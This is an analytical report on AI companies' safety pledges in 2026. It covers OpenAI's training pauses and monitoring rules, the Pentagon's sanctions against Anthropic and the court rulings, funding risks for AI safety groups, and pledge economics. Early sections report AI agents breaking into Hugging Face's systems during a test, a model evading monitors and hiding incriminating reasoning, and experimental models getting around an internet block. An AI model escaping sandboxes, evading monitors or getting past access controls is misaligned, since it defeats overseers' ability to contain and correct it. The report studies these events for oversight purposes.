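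Shortly before, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI cut back more of its work as a result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

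OpenAI at first presented the slowdown as a response to both the incident and the Astra results, but in its 1 September account it linked the two-week pause specifically to the incident. The pledge in the framework therefore explains the restrictions on Astra better than the pause in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it planned to revise, and told reporters that the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach.

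Under its new measures, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and its other systems, and used simulated attackers to test the barriers. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

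### On what evidence work resumed

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the restart only briefly, stating that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It gives much more detail on why OpenAI thought Astra itself was safe to release. By then the company had confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

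OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, along with a deliberate opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of attempting the task. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

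These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and training can teach a model to behave well in tests without making it trustworthy elsewhere. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol, which matters because OpenAI had made monitoring one of its main safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

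In September OpenAI paused training again for 11 days after experimental models got around a block on internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, so it began a little over three weeks after the large run restarted. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI then barred internet access for all frontier-model training. The safeguards that justified the August restart apparently had a gap, although OpenAI stopped training again when it found the gap.

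### How far the two cases can be compared

OpenAI was responding to worrying results from its own tests and an incident from its own evaluation. No outside event forced the company to choose between its pledge and its survival, so the case can't show how the Preparedness Framework would hold up if OpenAI lost its main investors or the government pressed it to release a model.

The Astra case shows that a leading company can halt important training for weeks and stay at the frontier. This weakens the claim that any pause means falling hopelessly behind. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, which was about safeguards that a single company might be unable to build. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical, and nobody knows what it would have done if adequate safeguards had taken two years.

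OpenAI also judged its own compliance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The revised framework also has an escape clause, which lets OpenAI loosen its requirements under certain conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

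The contrast between the companies is weaker still because Anthropic slowed down too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after a series of incidents with misaligned models, both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Anthropic did so months after dropping its promise to pause. A written pledge may therefore matter less than how alarmed a company's leaders are, at least when the pause is short. A pledge could still matter when the evidence warrants alarm and the leaders are not alarmed, but neither case tested that.

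### The White House accord and its auditors

After these incidents, attention turned to whether outsiders could check the companies' promises. The main attempt at such checks so far is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, whose signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of December. In its public response to the accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin added to the list of complaints. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

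METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the auditors will need contracts that settle access and publication in advance. METR's reviewers learned more from internal material than from the public report, but Anthropic's power to redact limited what they could share. An auditor that a company hires and pays will have at least as much difficulty without such terms.

Cotra doubts that AI companies can be audited yet in the ordinary sense. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with agreed standards, but AI companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to be proved false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that others can debate it and develop standards. Until those standards exist, auditors can probably check whether a company carried out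 the tests and security measures it promised, but they will find it much harder to judge whether those were enough.

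## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published the safety policy that no longer promised a pause, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company give up its last two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every company that supplies the armed forces. This was a harder test of a safety restriction than OpenAI's pauses that summer, because Anthropic was risking billions of dollars in revenue, whereas the pauses delayed OpenAI by weeks.

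The shock was only partly external, because Anthropic knew which sanctions Hegseth had in mind and might have avoided them by agreeing to the Pentagon's demand.

### The two limits and the Pentagon's objection

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

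These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough for surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

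On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide how the Pentagon may use Claude.

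The Pentagon had a serious argument that commanders need to know a system will work when they rely on it, and that in a democracy elected governments normally decide how the armed forces may fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

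Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. An early Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the sanctions but accepted that the government had some reason to worry about Claude's reliability. These concerns are good reasons for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but weaker reasons to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

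### From the ultimatum to the sanctions

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

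Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

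Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Anthropic dropped its pause promise on the same day as the ultimatum, but no evidence connects the two. Dropping the promise gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, and Anthropic had presumably finished most of the rewrite before the meeting. Some influence is possible, because the Pentagon had been pressing the company for months by then.

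### What a supply chain risk designation does

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive technology contracts, including as a subcontractor. Congress created this power to protect government systems from sabotage and spying. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never before used the designation against an American company.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older, section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers technology for the Pentagon's national security systems. Under it, a contractor building an intelligence database for the Pentagon would have to leave Claude out, but could still use Claude to write advertisements for a civilian product. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went much further, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised it.

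The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explains the definition in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Congress gave that court sole power to review designations under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
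|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, data theft or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Suspended the sanctions, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
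| Final ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin's injunction in March suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while she considered the case. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and lawfully move to another supplier.

In August she ruled that the designation did not fit the law. Congress was concerned with hidden acts, such as a supplier slipping malicious code into a system, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She thought calling a company a potential adversary for insisting on contract terms would leave the law with no real limits.

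Lin also found little evidence that Anthropic posed a danger. The Pentagon's entire written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

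The government's lawyers replied at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*. The point is fair, since testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour, but it applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'. The argument also implied that Anthropic would have remained a risk even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

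Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited its statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The government had also kept trying to work with the company it was treating as a saboteur. By April, White House officials were discussing how to collaborate on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Together, the officials' statements and the government's conduct are strong evidence of retaliation, though officials could have been both angry about the criticism and worried about relying on Claude.

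Anthropic did not win on everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's reasoning

The appeals court took a different view from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

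Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the September ruling in the Pentagon's favour. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may manipulate a product to "deny" its function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. He accepted that the company had good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

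The majority also rejected Anthropic's argument that it cannot access a model once it is installed, reasoning that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. It held that Hegseth did not have to try a milder measure and could break with Anthropic completely rather than slowly review every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority also thought that the lack of advance notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the company had since received the Pentagon's reasons, objected and lost. It rejected the free-speech claim because it found that Hegseth had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. In its view, the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

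There was little evidence that Claude would fail the military. Lin had examined one of the blocked requests, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". That worry is reasonable in general, but a limit that exists only in a contract can't shut down a model.

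The two courts can both be right about the laws, because section 3252 is worded more narrowly than the law the majority interpreted. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts disagree more directly about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech had led to the sanctions, and the majority found no such link.

### The dissent and the next supplier

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She later argued in her dissent that "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes, so it should mean something similarly deceptive. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

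Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning seems right, because leading AI companies all train their models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading a secretary could treat those refusals as a supply chain risk even if the company had acted honestly. What happened to Anthropic might also deter a supplier from adding a safety limit later.

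On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

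The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling. The two sides have not announced a settlement.

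### What the refusal cost

Agencies began to drop Claude within hours of Trump's post. In the four weeks before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full sanctions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September, according to Defense News, it said the designation had already cost it billions. Both figures come from Anthropic, which had a legal reason to stress the harm. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Judge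 Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already blocking most of the sanctions by then.

The second designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic's victory before Lin did not remove the label. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors after the September ruling to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it isn't used in any Pentagon work, so Anthropic can lose business that the legal ban does not cover.

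Anthropic and the government never cut ties completely. Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside its competitors.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. The deal's exact terms are unclear. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the press later obtained. He was describing a competitor on the day it took his company's place, so his account of the deal is not neutral.

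Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The order and his remark both suggest that rivals accepted the wording Anthropic had refused. Those rivals could still have obtained technical safeguards or separate assurances, and Amodei's complaint implies that OpenAI obtained something similar.

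Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Their employers' contracts therefore don't show that everyone in the industry thought the limits unreasonable.

### Why these two limits held

Hegseth had told Amodei about the likely sanctions two days before Anthropic refused, so the case shows that the company would accept a large loss to keep at least some of its restrictions on military use. But Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of the others, and the two it kept were the ones it cared about most, so the case is not evidence that its restrictions in general can withstand pressure.

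The most plausible reason Anthropic treated the pause promise differently is that a long pause would have hurt its business more. Refusing the Pentagon put many customers at risk, but Anthropic could keep training and selling its best models, which a long pause would have stopped. Competition alone can't explain the difference, because OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic in both situations.

The military limits were also easier to apply. A decision to pause depended on ambiguous test results, whereas the Pentagon asked Anthropic to sign a contract without two existing prohibitions, and Anthropic could either sign or refuse. It could answer Hegseth without settling where mass surveillance begins, which was still open to argument.

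Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on these subjects in a January essay, so retreating a month later would have been embarrassing. This probably strengthened his position, but it can't be the whole explanation, since many people had also regarded the pause promise as firm.

The courts helped Anthropic keep its limits, but they weren't the reason it first refused, since the refusal came a month before the first injunction. Nobody knows whether the company would have kept the limits through a year of full sanctions.

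The rule that survived covers only Claude, so the Pentagon can still use another company's model for autonomous weapons or surveillance if the law and that company's contract allow it.

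## How AI safety organisations can prepare for lost funding

Anthropic could risk the Pentagon's business because it had many other customers. Few independent AI safety groups have that protection. Most of their money comes from a small number of donors, several of whose fortunes rise and fall with technology shares.

### Who pays for independent research in 2026

Philanthropic money for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a small grant-making platform, covers 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025.

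| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none of them AI companies or their staff |
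| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller donors |
| Six others | $93 million | Various |

These figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because a few of the funders give money to one another. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November, and Longview's figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

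Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 54% of the total, or 62% if the OpenAI Foundation's money does not arrive. Its share in 2025 was about 72%, so the field has become less dependent on it. A common measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. These 13 funders score about 3, so funding is about as concentrated as if three funders split the total equally.

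Even that overstates the number of separate donors. Besides funding Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Tallinn provided the rest, and both men also give through Lightcone Commons. A research group could have grants from all three funders and still depend on two people.

Some well-known groups depend almost entirely on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger gifts to the non-profit, which tracks progress in AI. Coefficient Giving gave 98% of the $26.7 million listed for 2026.

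### Why several donors could lose money at once

About 73% of the expected giving for 2026 comes from five funders whose money was made mainly in technology. They are Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences (funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife) and a new fund from the German technology investor Jan Beckers. The donors don't publish their current holdings, and some may have since moved much of their wealth into safer assets.

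The money that many groups hope for next is more exposed. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that philanthropies are already talking to potential donors among AI companies' staff. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that insiders could not yet sell billions of their shares. Within a week the price was below $83. An employee who had planned a gift based on the opening price, and could not yet sell, would have seen its value fall by more than a quarter.

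On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. For example, a chip maker might buy shares in an AI developer that rents computing power from a data centre, and the data centre might have borrowed money to buy the chip maker's products. If the developer earns less than expected, the data centre may lose its tenant and its lenders may lose their money. The chip maker then loses a customer and part of its investment.

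According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expected the biggest cloud computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. It put their total debts and other commitments above $4 trillion, and said these could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

The links the Bank described in the financial system also connect the donors. Shares in Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic could all fall in the same month because of trouble at one data-centre company, even one the donors have never heard of. On 5 November, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell 9% and 15%, and the data-centre operator CoreWeave fell 12%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Bank found that November's swings had so far spread little to other markets, and prices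 partly recovered.

Donors don't necessarily cut grants in proportion to their lost wealth, as Open Philanthropy's steady spending in 2023 showed. Its pause in new grants and its higher standards are probably a better guide to what would happen in a market crash. Groups with signed agreements would mostly get their money, but those awaiting a renewal would wait longer, and more of them would fail to get one.

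### How long a group can keep going

An organisation's runway in years is its reserves divided by its yearly shortfall, the amount by which its spending exceeds its remaining income. Multiplying by 12 gives the runway in months.

Suppose a research group spends $6 million a year, has just enough income to cover it, and holds $3 million in reserve. If a funder that pays 70% of its budget stops, the shortfall is $4.2 million a year and the runway is

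12 × 3 / 4.2 ≈ 8.6 months.

The same group would be much safer with four equal funders, provided that only one of them stopped.

| What happens | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| A funder paying 70% stops | $4.2 million | 8.6 months |
| One of four equal funders stops | $1.5 million | 24 months |
| Three of the four stop together | $4.5 million | 8 months |
| Three stop, and the reserves lose 40% of their value | $4.5 million | 4.8 months |

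After losing three funders, the group is slightly worse off than the one that relied on a single large donor. Having more funders therefore helps only if they don't stop giving at the same time.

A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the four has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance of losing at least three in the same year is

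4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037,

or about 1 in 270. If one market crash would stop three of them, and a crash has a 10% chance of happening, the figure is at least 1 in 10. A group could have four grant agreements and still face nearly the same risk as a group with one.

The case in the last row of the table could happen. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio, so that it has more money in the situations where its work matters most. This makes some sense, because rapid progress in AI would probably raise both the share prices and the need for research. But if the shares fell, the reserves would shrink just when donors had less to give.

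In an ordinary year, eight months is long enough to apply to several funders. For example, Coefficient Giving promises decisions on its open calls within three months. But eight months may be too short after a shock to the whole field, when the remaining funders may not have enough staff to give more quickly. Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to do so after FTX failed.

### What each kind of protection costs

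Savings are the simplest protection. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and stayed open by drawing on its assets, which fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The low revenue may reflect the timing of large grants more than a loss of support, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Either way, a group without savings would have had to lay off staff it would soon want to rehire.

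A group that holds a reserve gives up the work that money could have paid for. The $3 million in the example would run the group for six months. Donors may also prefer to give to groups that look short of money, which penalises those that keep reserves. Donors can remove this penalty by stating how large a reserve they expect and including it in their grants.

Multi-year grants move some of the risk to the funder, which gives up the freedom to change its mind even though this year's best project may be obsolete in three years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions $68 million for Epoch AI over three years as well as the Redwood grant. Epoch's donor list shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total, so Coefficient seems to be paying in yearly instalments. Later instalments may never arrive if the donor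 fails, as some of FTX's grantees found, so a group should count only money it has received as part of its reserves.

Adding funders takes staff time, since each has its own forms, deadlines and reports, but it can be worth it. FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won commitments from five main funders during 2025, partly to "weather funding environment changes". They were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and an AI Safety Fund supported by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum.

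FAR.AI did not publish what share of its funding each funder provides, so outsiders can't calculate how long its money would last if one left. Three of its five listed funders rely on technology fortunes, and Manifund thinks the AI Safety Fund is winding down. Having several funders protects FAR.AI well against one losing interest, but less well against a crash in technology shares.

An organisation with many funders can still depend on a few of them for its general costs. Apart Research, which helps people around the world start working on AI safety, had by its own account one of the more diverse sets of funders among similar groups, yet in 2025 it had to appeal to the public at short notice to stay open. Much of its money was for particular research projects, and it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund for general costs.

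Apart had exceeded the requirements of its previous grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so it was confident that the fund would renew its support. But the fund was short of money. It had given away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Apart later said that it should have followed its funders' finances more closely and not assumed that its income would keep rising. One donor on Manifund gave $100,000 towards Apart's appeal.

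*Announcing Trace* describes a public database that by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion in AI safety grants from more than 800 funders. The database includes rough estimates as well as confirmed grants, but groups can still use it to check more easily whether two of their funders draw on the same donor.

An organisation would benefit most from a new funder whose wealth comes from a different source than its current funders' wealth. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, though its donors may still own technology shares. Governments can keep paying after a market crash, but the American cancellations of 2025 showed that government grants carry political risk. A group with one government grant and one private grant is better protected than a group with two of either kind.

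A bridge fund pays a group's costs for a few months while the group looks for a new funder. In April 2026 Lyptus Research received two bridge grants, of $100,000 and $50,000, through Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a larger programme that gives about 40 people budgets to approve grants quickly between its main rounds. The budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started, though they cover new projects as well as emergencies.

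That sum could rescue many small groups one at a time, but if Coefficient Giving stopped making grants, it would replace about a week of them. A bridge fund large enough for that emergency would have to keep hundreds of millions of dollars idle, in cash or government bonds rather than the donors' own shares.

The fund would also need people to decide who gets the money. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, but very few advisers can judge the proposals, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A simple rule agreed in advance would help, as it did when Soros paid former Soviet scientists within four months. For example, the fund could promise to cover three months of costs for any group that had passed an ordinary grant review in the past two years and then lost a funder through no fault of its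 own. Such a rule would get money out quickly but would support some weak projects.

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests permanently so that it can fund its work from the returns. If a group can safely withdraw 4% a year, it needs $150 million to cover an annual budget of $6 million. That is close to Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research group called Resolution. Endowments suit a data series or archive that must last for decades. They make less sense for a small laboratory whose subject may change completely within a few years. A group that never has to ask for money may also continue long after its work has stopped being useful.

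Contracts bring in money that doesn't depend on donors. Epoch AI has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the investment firm Bridgewater and the EU's AI Office. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and it looks for projects that let it publish its findings. Contract work still takes researchers away from questions nobody will pay them to study. It also gives a group that evaluates AI companies a reason to stay on good terms with them. In a market crash, AI companies and investment firms might cancel first, so public bodies are safer clients.

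A group that shares its data and writes down its methods loses less of its work when its money runs out. CERN's teams had 33 months to pass on what their Russian colleagues knew, but a group whose donor goes bankrupt won't get that much notice. It could publish its data and code as it goes along, write down how it runs its experiments, and agree with another group on who would continue a long series of measurements. If this took 5% of staff time, it would cost the group in the example up to $300,000 a year. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because publishing them could help people who want to misuse a model. The group could leave a copy of these tests with an AI safety institute instead.

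### Saving money when the work is urgent

Many people in the field think advanced AI could transform the world within a few years, and that money in the bank is therefore wasted. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. If the groups that share this year's $1.85 billion each saved six months of spending, more than $900 million would fund no research for the time being.

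This is a strong argument against endowments and against reserves that would last many years. It is weaker against a reserve of several months, because replacing a trained team takes time, and the late NIH renewals showed how quickly groups can lose junior staff. If a group expects the next three years to be decisive, spending one of them rebuilding its staff would be a serious setback.

Some crashes would make the work less urgent, since companies with less money would build AI more slowly. But share prices can fall because of debt, interest rates or politics while the technology keeps improving. The Bank of England noted that AI abilities continued to grow during months when investors' hopes rose and fell.

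Coefficient also wants groups to expand now to make good use of the donations it expects from the AI boom, though it admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. The field has missed out on expected money before, and not only from FTX. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety that seems never to have arrived. A group can expand safely on a signed grant, but if it signs a five-year lease because Anthropic's staff may become donors, it risks being unable to pay the rent if Anthropic's share price falls.

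### Whether a crash would help to restrict AI

Some campaigners think an AI crash would be an opportunity to win restrictions on AI. Companies that had lost money and public confidence would have more trouble resisting legal limits, and a movement of workers, artists and others with complaints about AI could press for them. These campaigners want donors to fund such groups before a crash, because there would be little time to organise afterwards.

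In November 2026, by contrast, political opposition came first and helped to cause a fall in technology shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reports that shares fell two days after American voters rejected data centres in the midterm elections. Investors feared that new limits would delay construction, though they also worried about debt and about whether AI would earn enough. Campaigners may therefore not need to wait for a crash.

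A crash could also weaken the campaigners. Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, was an early investor in Anthropic. If AI shares collapsed, he would probably have less to give to groups that want to restrict AI. Companies short of revenue might cut their safety teams or seek more military and surveillance work, as some campaigners expect. A campaign group that hopes to act during a crash would need to have its money in cash before the crash begins.

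## How voluntary safety pledges can be made to last

A company can help a safety pledge survive a shock by choosing its wording and who checks it, and other people can influence the consequences of breaking it. The company can't store up willingness to keep an expensive pledge the way a research group can save money.

### When a self-interested company keeps its word

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep a safety pledge as long as

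cost of keeping it < chance of punishment for a breach × penalty.

The cost includes the company's spending on safeguards and the sales it loses by waiting. The penalty includes fines and lost customers. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of keeping the pledge | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | Kept |
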